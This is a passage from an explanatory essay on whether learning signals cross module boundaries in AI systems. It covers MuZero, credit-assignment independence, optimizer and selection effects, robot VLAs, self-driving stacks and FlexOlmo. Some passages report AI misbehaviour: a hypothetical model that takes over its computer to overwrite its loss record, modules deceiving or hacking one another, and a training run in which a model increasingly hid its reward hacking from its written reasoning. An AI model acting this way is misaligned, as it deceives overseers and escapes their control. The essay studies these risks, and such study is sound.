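MuZero has a related weakness in practice. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He and colleagues, 2023) reports that its model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those it had learned from, which limited how much the agent could improve by planning. MuZero plans by searching a tree of possible action sequences. Its policy partly makes up for the weakness by steering the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

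MuZero's model is not wishful in the way that Ned's vision is, because its loss penalises predictions that are too high as well as those that are too low, and observed rewards keep correcting it. Value predictions are corrected less directly, because their targets come from the tree search, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes, and the search relies on the model. What the model can leave out is a greater problem for anyone who wants to inspect what the agent expects. Dreamer's states have to support a reconstruction of the scene, which a person can look at, whereas MuZero's need to contain only what helps to predict reward, value and policy. This is one way to let practical needs shape the predictor, as Demski wanted, but it gives up a description of the world that would serve other goals.

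### Would such borders last?

In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski asks why learners ever respect borders like these. A belief is accurate when it matches the world, so an agent could in principle make its beliefs more accurate by changing the world. We can write a predictor's loss as $L(\theta, D(\theta))$, where $D(\theta)$ is the data, which the predictions may influence. Ordinary training follows the gradient through the first argument only, as if a stop-gradient were applied to the data.

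Demski argues that this restraint arises naturally in prediction. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly wrong in a way that made the next question much easier. Training would weaken the parts that gave the wrong answer, then strengthen whatever parts answered the next question, including those that had not made it easier. The manipulating parts would take the penalty but share the benefit, so training would tend to remove them. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it is designed to pass credit back to earlier actions, which is why MONA has to block that credit.

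In several replies to the essay, commenters questioned whether the restraint would hold in a capable system. Wei Dai accepted that training would not favour manipulating future questions, but warned that it might produce a model with its own goal, such as making the recorded loss small. Such a model would pursue this goal by answering well for a long time, but once capable enough, it might take over the computer and overwrite the record. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because trained models would probably acquire simpler goals that do not depend on a detailed picture of the machine they run on.

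In another reply, a commenter argued that a model able to reason could work out that it was ignoring useful ways to influence the world, and would then start to use them. The commenter also expected any limit that did hold to handicap a powerful system too much. Demski answered that his claim covered only the incentives from training, and only "if the rules of the game remain intact". He had himself long assumed that engineered limits of this kind would fail. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that although MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacking, a model might still hack for reasons it acquired elsewhere in training. An outer training loop that selects models by their long-run results could also restore the incentive.

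Byrnes replies to the broader worry that an agent with differently trained parts must be unstable. A person who owns a chess program does not mind that it isn't designed to promote world peace. Someone who could rewire their own brain would have good reason not to train their eyesight to maximise pleasure, because they would no longer see the world accurately. A capable agent might therefore want to keep its predictor separate. But Byrnes also warns that the parts could try to deceive or hack one another. The danger would be greatest in the middle of training, when the planning part can already undermine the others but does not yet endorse the way it was built.

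## When is a module boundary really closed to learning signals?

A module boundary is closed to learning signals only if nothing beyond it can influence how the module learns. A stop-gradient does not ensure this, because it blocks only the backward pass. The final score can still influence a module through parameters it shares with other modules, the optimizer, the choice of which trained system to keep, and the people who tune the system. A diagram of the learning algorithm is enough to test whether a single update treats the modules independently, but that test misses most of these routes.

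### A test for independent updates

*Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) examines when a learner can change one decision without disturbing the others. Its example is a taqueria whose customers fall ill from the meat in the burritos. The cook who adds the meat should change what they do, but the cook who heats the tortillas should not, because the quesadillas still depend on that skill.

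A learner has this property if its parts start with separate parameters and every round of training gives them independent updates. Independence here means that one update reveals nothing about another to someone who already knows the parameters before the update and the record of what happened. To make this precise, let $K(s)$ be the length of the shortest computer program that prints $s$. The information that $s$ and $t$ have in common is then

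$$I(s : t) = K(s) + K(t) - K(s, t)$$

A book and its translation have a great deal in common, because a program that prints both can reuse much of its work. Two separate records of coin tosses have nothing in common, so they are *algorithmically independent*. Chang and colleagues require the same of the updates $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T$, given the record $x$ and the current parameters $f$:

$$I(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T \mid x, f) = 0 \quad \text{(up to a constant)}$$

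No general method can compute $K$, so they instead inspect a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that the algorithm computes from it. Two updates are *d-separated* if no open path connects them. Knowing a quantity closes any path that runs through it, unless two of the path's arrows meet there. In that case, the path is closed until the quantity is known. For example, two dice rolls are independent, but knowing their sum lets someone work out one from the other.

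In practice, applying the test usually means checking whether two updates share an intermediate value that is not part of the record. In the two-parameter example from the first section, end-to-end training uses the final error of −3 in both gradients, so the updates fail. With a stop-gradient and a local target, module 1 uses its own error of −0.5 and only module 2 uses the final error of −3, so the updates pass.

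Going from the diagram back to the definition requires assuming *faithfulness*, which means that independence occurs only where the diagram shows it. This is a strong assumption for a deterministic program. The record and the parameters determine every update exactly, so once they are known, one update gives no further information about another, whatever the diagram looks like. The test is therefore best understood as a check on how an algorithm is wired, not as a measurement of how much information crosses the module boundary.

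### Two doors

Suppose an agent goes through door A, then through door B, and earns a reward of 1. It has learned this well enough to expect a total reward of 1 before it reaches door A. Then door B stops working and the agent earns 0, although door A is still the right choice.

A simple policy-gradient method compares the total return with the usual return and credits both decisions with the difference, 0 − 1 = −1. The agent becomes less likely to choose either door. A one-step value method instead keeps an estimate of what each choice is worth, and corrects it using only the immediate reward and the next estimate:

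$$\delta_A = 0 + Q_B - Q_A = 0 + 1 - 1 = 0, \qquad \delta_B = 0 - Q_B = -1$$

Only the estimate for door B changes, but this independence lasts for just one update. If the estimate for B falls to 0.5, and no other choice in the second room has a higher estimate, the next correction for A is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that parts become dependent over many updates, and they expect this when parts have to learn to work together.

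### Which algorithms pass

Multi-step value methods fail the test because of the shared return. Policy-gradient methods fail even without a shared return, because the probabilities of all possible actions have to add up to 1. To ensure this, the algorithm divides each action's score by the sum of all the scores, and this sum enters every update.

| Method | Independent updates | Separate parameters | Passes |
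|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | No, they share the sum of scores | Sometimes | No |
| Multi-step value methods | No, they share a sum of returns | Sometimes | No |
| Deep Q-network (one network estimates the value of every action) | Yes | No | No |
| Q-learning or SARSA with a table of values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloned Vickrey society (CVS) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The one-step methods pass only when no two situations in an episode lead to the same next situation. If two did, their updates would use the same estimate.

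CVS was the only neural-network method Chang and colleagues knew of that passed, though they note that designers could easily adapt other methods by giving each action its own network. In CVS, each action has its own network, and the networks bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, pays the second-highest bid, and receives the immediate reward plus the highest bid at the next step. A network therefore does best by bidding what its action is worth.

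Chang and colleagues tested whether independence helps an agent adapt. The agent first learned a short sequence of choices, such as A, B, C, then had to learn one that differed in a single choice, such as A, B, D. CVS adapted faster than PPO, a common policy-gradient method, in all nine transfer tasks, although the two had learned the original tasks at similar speeds. The gap was widest when the last of three choices changed. In that case, PPO needed 13.9 times as many samples as CVS, and a version of PPO with a separate network for each action needed 6.1 times as many. In that version, the first two choices got worse before they recovered, even though they didn't need to change.

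Separate networks therefore explain only part of the advantage. Independent updates may explain the rest, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect because CVS also learns values where PPO learns probabilities. In a second experiment, the agents learned one task, then another, and then returned to the first. CVS relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO, but PPO with separate networks did just as well as CVS, so separate networks were enough to produce the full advantage. All these networks had only two hidden layers of 20 units, and CVS took about twice as long to run as PPO on the same number of samples.

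### Shared parameters and shared scales

Two modules that share parameters have no real boundary between them, because each loss changes parameters that both modules use. Sometimes this is deliberate. GRAM, for example, lets part of the gradient from sensitive text update the core. MONA's boundary is in time, and the same language model is on both sides of it. Information can also cross a boundary without a shared gradient, through soft concept values or a copied readout like SOLO's.

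Modules can also influence each other through the *optimizer*, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its squares. Suppose module 1's gradient is steadily 1 and module 2's is steadily 7. With separate averages, both modules move one full step, because 1/√1 and 7/√49 both equal 1. Some variants save memory by keeping one average for many parameters. If the two modules shared an average, it would be (1 + 49)/2 = 25, and module 1 would move a fifth of a step. If module 2 then improved until its gradient was 1, module 1 would move five times as fast, although its own error had not changed.

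Standard Adam keeps a separate average of squared gradients for every parameter, but these averages change slowly. Suppose a parameter has long received gradients of 10 from the final loss, and an engineer then closes the boundary, leaving only a local gradient of 1. With the usual setting, the average keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, so after 1,000 steps it has fallen only from 100 to about 37. The parameter then moves at about a sixth of the speed it would have with a fresh average. Many training programs also shrink all gradients together when their combined size exceeds a limit, which again makes one module's step depend on another's error.

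The proof by Chang and colleagues excludes such effects by assuming the optimizer handles each part separately. These effects mostly change how fast a module learns rather than what it learns, so they probably carry little specific information about the final task.

### Choosing by the final score

Selection is a more serious route for learning signals to cross a module boundary. Suppose a team trains eight systems with strict gradient isolation and keeps the one with the best final score. The team has then used the final score to choose among eight versions of module 1. One such choice can convey at most 3 bits, very little compared with the gradients from a whole training run, but repeated choices add up and can favour behaviour that no gradient rewarded.

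Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* using *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, an agent played a game against its own previous move. The table shows its reward at each step.

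| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ but raises the next one by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents on the immediate reward alone, so an agent that learned as intended would always defect. The agents almost always defected under ordinary training but often learned to cooperate under population-based training, although each agent still learned only from its immediate reward. Cooperation was most common with large populations and short intervals between selection steps. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and short intervals give selection more chances to copy it.

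Krueger and colleagues also replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used a policy gradient to maximise total reward over an interval of one or more steps. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the interval was longer than one step. This supports the explanation that cooperation arises because the outer loop optimises reward over a longer horizon than the learner inside it.

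In a second test, with no game or actions, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying at the next step and become easy to predict. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, while those trained with large populations in population-based training often did.

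The results do not show that every kind of tuning is equally risky. Population-based training copies parameters as well as settings, so selection acts directly on what the learners have learned. Using the final score only to pick a learning rate influences the parameters much less.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner invests in the future, another gets the benefit. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, though small populations with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

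Moving learners between copies did not work as a remedy in a more complicated simulation of a news service, where showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. Population-based training made it more accurate sooner, but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Among learners with an accuracy above 60%, these changes were larger than under ordinary training at the same accuracy. Moving learners between copies did not significantly reduce them, perhaps because the copies had become so different that they needed different recommendations.

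Influence can also return through the data without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained agents on the same game with Q-learning, again for the immediate reward only. Although this kind of one-step method passes the independence test, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move sees cooperation earn about 0 and defection about −½, so cooperation can look better even to a learner that considers only immediate reward. The agents learned to cooperate only when they started with a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting and with cooperation as their supposed previous move. Otherwise, they always defected.

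### People, later training and written reasoning

Engineers can pass the final error across a module boundary even when the code blocks gradients there. In the first section's example with $b$ fixed at 3, the local target of 1.5 leads to an output of 4.5 instead of 6. An engineer who sees this might change the local target to 2, which would correct the output. The stop-gradient would still be in place, but the final error would have reached module 1 and changed what $h$ represents. Teams do the same on a larger scale when they rewrite concept labels or adjust local losses until the whole system performs better.

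Joint fine-tuning opens the boundary completely. Suppose training with the local target has ended at $h = 1.5$ and $b = 4$, and the right answer then changes to 9. If the boundary stays closed, $h$ remains 1.5 and $b$ rises to 6. If an engineer removes the stop-gradient and the local target, training with small steps brings $h$ to about 2.21 and $b$ to about 4.08. Nearly all of the change happens in module 1, whose output no longer has its stated meaning. The translation models' English drifted similarly under joint training.

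Training pressure can also reach a model's written reasoning, and the model may then stop mentioning its reward hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis of one such training run from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. The run was small and not part of any production model.

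### What an auditor could check

Chang and colleagues point out that programmers usually know the full diagram of an algorithm because they wrote it, so they can apply the test before training. An auditor with the code can do the same, and can list every parameter that more than one module uses.

The auditor can also test the border directly by running one training step twice, from the same start and on the same data, and changing only something beyond the border. In the two-parameter example, changing $b$ changes the gradient on $a$ in end-to-end training, but not with a stop-gradient and a local target. Comparing the module's parameters after the update, rather than its gradients, also reveals influence through shared averages and shared limits on gradient size. For a border between rewards, the auditor can change a model's written reasoning, keep its answer fixed and see whether the reward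 changes.

This experiment is stricter than the independence test of Chang and colleagues. The one-step value method passes their test because the estimate for door B was known before the update, but it fails this experiment because the correction for door A depends on that estimate. The independence test is enough for someone who wants to change one decision without retraining the others, but claiming that a module has learned nothing from the final task requires the stricter experiment.

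If a program selects among learners automatically, the auditor can add the selection step to the diagram, where it forms a path from the final score to every parameter. The auditor can then use simple games, like those of Krueger and colleagues, to test whether the complete procedure brings back an incentive that the inner learner was not supposed to have. They kept the games simple because a learner in a complicated environment may have an incentive but not yet be good enough to exploit it.

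The training code alone cannot show how many finished systems a team discarded, or why an engineer chose one local target over another. It also cannot show how an earlier joint run shaped the starting parameters, or whether a customer will later fine-tune everything together. Complete experiment records would answer some of these questions, if the team kept them.

The code also doesn't show how much one module affects another's learning through the environment. Chang and colleagues take the recorded experience as given, so their test ignores any effect that one module has on another's future data. In an agent like Dreamer, the policy's gradient never changes the world model, but the policy determines where the agent goes and therefore what the world model learns about. An auditor can see from the code that this route exists, but has to run the system in its environment to measure how much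 it matters.

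## When do builders of real systems let gradients cross between modules?

Builders mostly let gradients cross when one company owns all the modules and can measure how well the whole system performs. They block gradients when an untrained module would damage a valuable trained one, or when the modules learn from data that their owners will not share. Waymo and Tesla both train their self-driving systems end to end, but they differ over how to check the result.

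### Protecting what a robot already knows

A *vision-language model* receives images and text and produces text. It is a useful starting point for a robot because it already connects the word "spoon" with what a spoon looks like. But it generates text one token at a time, while a robot arm needs precise positions many times a second. Engineers therefore add an *action expert*, a smaller module that turns the model's internal vectors into continuous movements. The combined system is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) compares the added module to the brain's motor cortex.

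The action expert starts with random parameters. In the two-parameter example, the gradient on $a$ was multiplied by $b$, so a random $b$ could push $a$ the wrong way. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in π0, an earlier robot model whose action expert sends its gradient back into the vision-language model (the *backbone*). A π0 robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of trash instead. Freezing the backbone would protect its knowledge, but a robot with a frozen backbone scored 0%. Ordinary vision-language models are not trained on robot data, so their vectors lack much of what the action expert needs.

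Driess and colleagues instead block the gradient and give the backbone its own training signal. They compress each short sequence of movements into a few tokens, which the backbone learns to predict as if they were text. The backbone also continues to train on image captions and questions about pictures. The action expert learns to produce the same movements as continuous values. The robot moves using the action expert's output, so the movement tokens are needed only during training.

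The two modules meet only in the attention layers, where the action expert looks up information that the backbone has computed. It compares its queries $Q_a$ with the backbone's keys $K_b$ and its own keys $K_a$, then takes a weighted sum of the corresponding values $V_b$ and $V_a$:

$$(P_{ab},\, P_{aa}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}[K_b]^\top,\ Q_a K_a^\top\big), \qquad E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}[V_b] + P_{aa} V_a$$

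With these stop-gradients (sg), the two losses update separate parameters, so designers don't have to balance them with a weight like the $\lambda$ in joint concept models. Driess and colleagues stress that blocking the gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions.

In a table-clearing test, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform about as well as the insulated model. The extra training signal added about 20% to the computation, far less than the faster learning saved. However, π0 also lacked the movement tokens and the image-and-text data. π0-FAST, which has movement tokens but no action expert, learned as quickly as the insulated model, so the tokens probably explain most of the faster learning. But π0-FAST took twice as long to clear the table, because it has to generate its movements one token at a time.

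To test the stop-gradient, Driess and colleagues trained the same model without it. When the robot had to put objects into a drawer in an unfamiliar room, this version often failed to follow instructions and did significantly worse. On the table task, it did well when trained for one type of robot but completed less of the task when trained for many. Training on image-and-text data also helped models follow instructions, even without the stop-gradient. The stop-gradient is therefore one of two ways to protect the backbone's knowledge, and its benefit varied by task.

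These comparisons used ten trials per task for each model. On DROID, a public set of robot tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so their ranking on DROID is not certain.

### When modules hold one another back

The robot's backbone was already trained when the action expert was added. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) studied chains of modules that all start untrained. Each module only had to copy its input, one of ten symbols, through a layer of four units. A single module was easy to train, but each one added to the chain multiplied the training effort by about ten. With five modules, 8 of 10 runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

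Glasmachers then stacked copying modules on a network that recognises handwritten digits, which was about 99.3% accurate alone. With one extra module, accuracy stayed near 99%. With two, only 3 of 10 runs learned to recognise all ten digits. One run succeeded with three extra modules, and none did with four. While the later modules are untrained, the gradient that passes back through them is a poor guide for training the earlier ones.

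This result is a reason for caution about one kind of chain, not evidence of a general limit on depth. The copying modules had narrow layers and lacked the shortcut connections that carry gradients past layers in today's deep networks. Glasmachers calls the tasks somewhat contrived.

A second experiment shows a different kind of interference. A simulated robot had to choose five moves in advance to reach a goal on a small map. One module learned to predict the results of moves, and the other learned to choose moves using these predictions. When they trained together, the robot reached the goal in 47 of 100 runs. In the others, it learned to turn on the spot, which avoids penalties. Yet both modules learned perfectly well when trained separately, with the prediction module learning from random moves and the other using a finished predictor.

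A stop-gradient would not have fixed this, because the prediction module already learned only from its own errors. The modules interfered through the data, since the robot's moves determined which parts of the map the predictor learned about. Training the predictor first, on random moves, solved the problem, but random moves would explore a larger world very slowly. Glasmachers offers no general method for training modules separately.

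### Driving with readable intermediate steps

In the older design of a self-driving car, a perception module finds the objects around the car and passes a list of them to a separately developed planning module. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that this separation makes it easier to divide work between teams, but argue that it loses information at each interface and lets errors build up along the chain.

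UniAD, a driving system by Hu and colleagues, keeps separate modules but trains them together. The first modules track objects and map the road. The next ones forecast how the objects will move and which areas they will occupy, and the last plans the car's path. The modules pass learned vectors to one another instead of lists of objects. Each module has its own labelled target, so people can read its output. Hu and colleagues first train tracking and mapping for six epochs, then the whole system for twenty, because this made training more stable.

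The table shows how the plans changed as they added modules. The error is the average distance from the path in the recording.

| Modules | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion forecasts and planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All five tasks on shared features, in separate branches | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

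The system in the last row had targets for all five tasks but did worst, so the extra labels alone do not explain UniAD's advantage. How the modules build on one another also matters. Hu and colleagues varied the tasks and their connections but did not test the same modules with blocked gradients, so the results don't show how much UniAD gains from letting the planner's error reach perception.

Joint training did not make the perception modules noticeably worse at the tasks they are named for. Tracking scored 0.358 in the full system and 0.348 when the tracker trained without the other tasks. Lane mapping scored 0.302 and 0.305 respectively. These modules had labelled targets throughout training, unlike the "find" modules whose behaviour drifted from what their name describes.

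Correct outputs from every module are not enough to explain the plan, because the planner also receives a general view of the scene and can use information missing from the list of tracked objects. In some scenes, the tracker missed an object but the planned path remained reasonable. The additional information makes driving more robust, but someone who reads the list cannot be sure what the plan depended on.

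UniAD also uses one of its readable outputs, a map of the areas it predicts will be occupied, as a safeguard. While the car is driving, UniAD adjusts the planned path to keep it away from those areas. In a separate test, this lowered the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, but moved the path slightly further from the recorded one. The adjustment needs a readable map but no gradient, because it happens after training.

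*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* tested UniAD's plans only against recordings, where the car's choices cannot affect what happens next. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD had not been shown to work in a test where the car's choices do have an effect. A system could also score well on recordings without all of UniAD's modules. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports one that had a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds, compared with UniAD's 0.71%, and ran 3.4 times as fast. UniAD's lasting influence was on the training goal. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes UniAD as a turning point because it optimised perception and prediction to support planning.

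### What Tesla and Waymo do with the interface

Tesla replaced its separate modules with one large network that receives camera images and produces driving actions. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who heads the company's AI team, explains that the modular system was easier to debug, but its interface between perception and planning was poorly defined and lost important information. Engineers also found it hard to write down what people want from a driver, such as when it is worth entering the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle.

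Tesla's engineers can still get readable outputs from the network, including objects, traffic lights and reasons in plain language. Elluswamy says that these outputs help with debugging and provide some assurance of safety, but that only the driving actions matter in the car. A correct output shows that the information was available in the network, but not that the driving action depended on it.

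Waymo also lets gradients cross between modules. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned vectors and train on error signals that pass through the whole system. One part combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, and another uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes. Both feed a third part that predicts what others on the road will do and proposes a path.

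The model also produces structured descriptions of objects and roads, which Waymo uses to check its decisions, run simulations and provide feedback for training. Understanding AI explains that engineers can test each part on its own job, for example by checking whether the sensor module has found every object in a scene. Waymo therefore keeps one benefit of modularity, separate testing, even though it doesn't train the modules separately.

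Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a large collection of specialised modules became impossible to maintain, and that fewer, larger models work better. But a separate validation layer still checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard at the company's scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

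These statements come from competitors, and neither company supports them with a test of one driving system trained both ways. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo because of its long head start. Understanding AI says both sides probably exaggerate their differences, and notes that Wayve, which also promotes a single network, includes a "safety expert" subsystem in its own diagram.

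Waymo's checks are also not fully independent. The network that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them, so if the sensors' shared processing misses an object, both the paths and the signals could fail to account for it. Waymo uses another model, the Critic, to find bad driving, partly so that the driving model is not evaluating itself. But Waymo derives the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so all three may miss the same things.

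### Experts that their owners can withdraw

Organisations may want to improve a shared language model without handing over their private text. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a mixture-of-experts model for this purpose. Every data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters, and copies the model's feed-forward layers to make a new expert. The owner trains this copy on private text alongside the original expert, keeping the original and all attention layers frozen. The owner then shares the trained expert but not the text.

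The router, which chooses experts for each token, normally learns by comparing all of them on all the data, which is impossible here. Each owner therefore trains only one row of the router, $r_i$, against the frozen row for the public expert, $r_{\text{pub}}$. For a token with vector $x$, expert $i$ is preferred to the public expert when

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

The negative number $b_i$ makes each private expert slightly harder to select, because it was not trained alongside the other private experts. After combining the experts, the developer can tune the router on public text that resembles the private data.

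GRAM also has removable modules, but a single developer trains them all in one run. In *FlexOlmo*, gradients from one owner's text never reach another owner's expert. The table shows average scores over 24 tasks for a model with experts in mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, experts trained without the frozen public expert | 38.8 |
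| Best earlier method of combining separately trained models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, router not tuned | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same data but twice the computation | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo beat joint training when both used the same computation but scored 3.7 points lower when both used the same data. So separate training can help or hurt performance, depending on whether computation or data is scarce. The gap was larger for some skills, such as code, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and joint training on all the data scored 27.0.

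The second row shows how much the experts depend on their shared starting point. Without the frozen public expert, they diverged too much to work well together. SOLO's blocks similarly did better with a shared readout, though no gradient crossed between blocks.

An owner withdraws by removing their expert and its router row from the model. When Shi and colleagues removed an expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. Without router tuning, the withdrawal is complete, because no other part of the model has learned from that owner's text. With tuning, it is slightly less complete, because a classifier that has seen the private text picks the public samples used for tuning, and the other router rows adjust while the expert is still present.

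Sharing an expert can also reveal some of the text it learned from. The researchers gave models the beginnings of 10,000 mathematical documents and tried ten times to get them to reproduce the rest of each one. They recovered 0.1% of the documents from the public model, which had not been trained on them, 0.7% from FlexOlmo and 1.6% from a model trained entirely on the mathematical data. For sensitive text, they recommend training methods that put a formal limit on what an expert can reveal.

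### Pipelines of several models

Many AI products chain several models. One might turn a question into a search query, and another might write an answer from the results. The models exchange text, so ordinary gradients cannot pass between them. Developers can reward every model for the quality of the final answer, but then they have to run the rest of the pipeline for each attempt. They can instead reward each model for its own output, which takes less compute but may improve something the next model does not need.

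*Optimas* (2025) describes a way to make a local reward predict the global one. Each component $k$ gets a learned reward $r_k$, which scores its output $y_k$ given its input $x_k$. If $r_k$ prefers one output to another, the preferred output should also lead to a final result at least as good on average:

$$r_k(x_k, y_k^+) > r_k(x_k, y_k^-) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y_k^+] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y_k^-]$$

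To train the local reward $r_k$, the method runs the pipeline up to component $k$, samples two outputs, and runs the later components on each to estimate the final reward $R$. Suppose one search query leads to a correct answer in 8 of 10 runs and another in 5 of 10. The method then trains $r_k$ to score the first query higher. As the components change, the method updates the local rewards so that they still match the global one.

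This reward takes only local inputs, but it was learned from the final result, so credit still crosses between the models even though no gradient does. The search queries could therefore become unreadable, as the English did when the translators were trained jointly.

### Will separate modules survive competition?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services with bounded tasks rather than one agent that does everything. Richard Ngo and other critics reply that systems trained end to end will perform better, and that such training will blur the boundaries between the parts.

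Self-driving systems support the critics' case for letting gradients cross between modules during training. Tesla and Waymo both moved from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models, which they train end to end. Where modules remain, they exchange learned vectors whose meaning nobody specified. Experiments on block-wise training also support the critics, because language models whose blocks were trained without gradients from other blocks predicted text somewhat worse than models trained end to end, even in the best cases.

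But end-to-end training has not removed the need for separate parts. Waymo still considers an independent check essential. Pipelines of models that exchange text are closer to Drexler's services, though methods like *Optimas* train the pipelines' components on the final result, as the critics would expect. So a system can look modular to its users while its parts adapt to one another.

Robots and *FlexOlmo* show that systems that block gradients can be competitive, but neither is a clear example of bounded services. The robot's two modules work on the same task and are useful together. *FlexOlmo* divides its experts by who owns the data, and several can contribute to a single word.

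Their reasons for blocking gradients may also differ in how long they last. The robot's backbone needs protection because engineers attach an untrained module to it. That reason could disappear if future models learn about images, language and movement together from the start. *FlexOlmo*'s separation could become less attractive to anyone who is allowed to pool the data and has more compute, because joint training then gives better results. A hospital that is not allowed to share its records would still need the separation.
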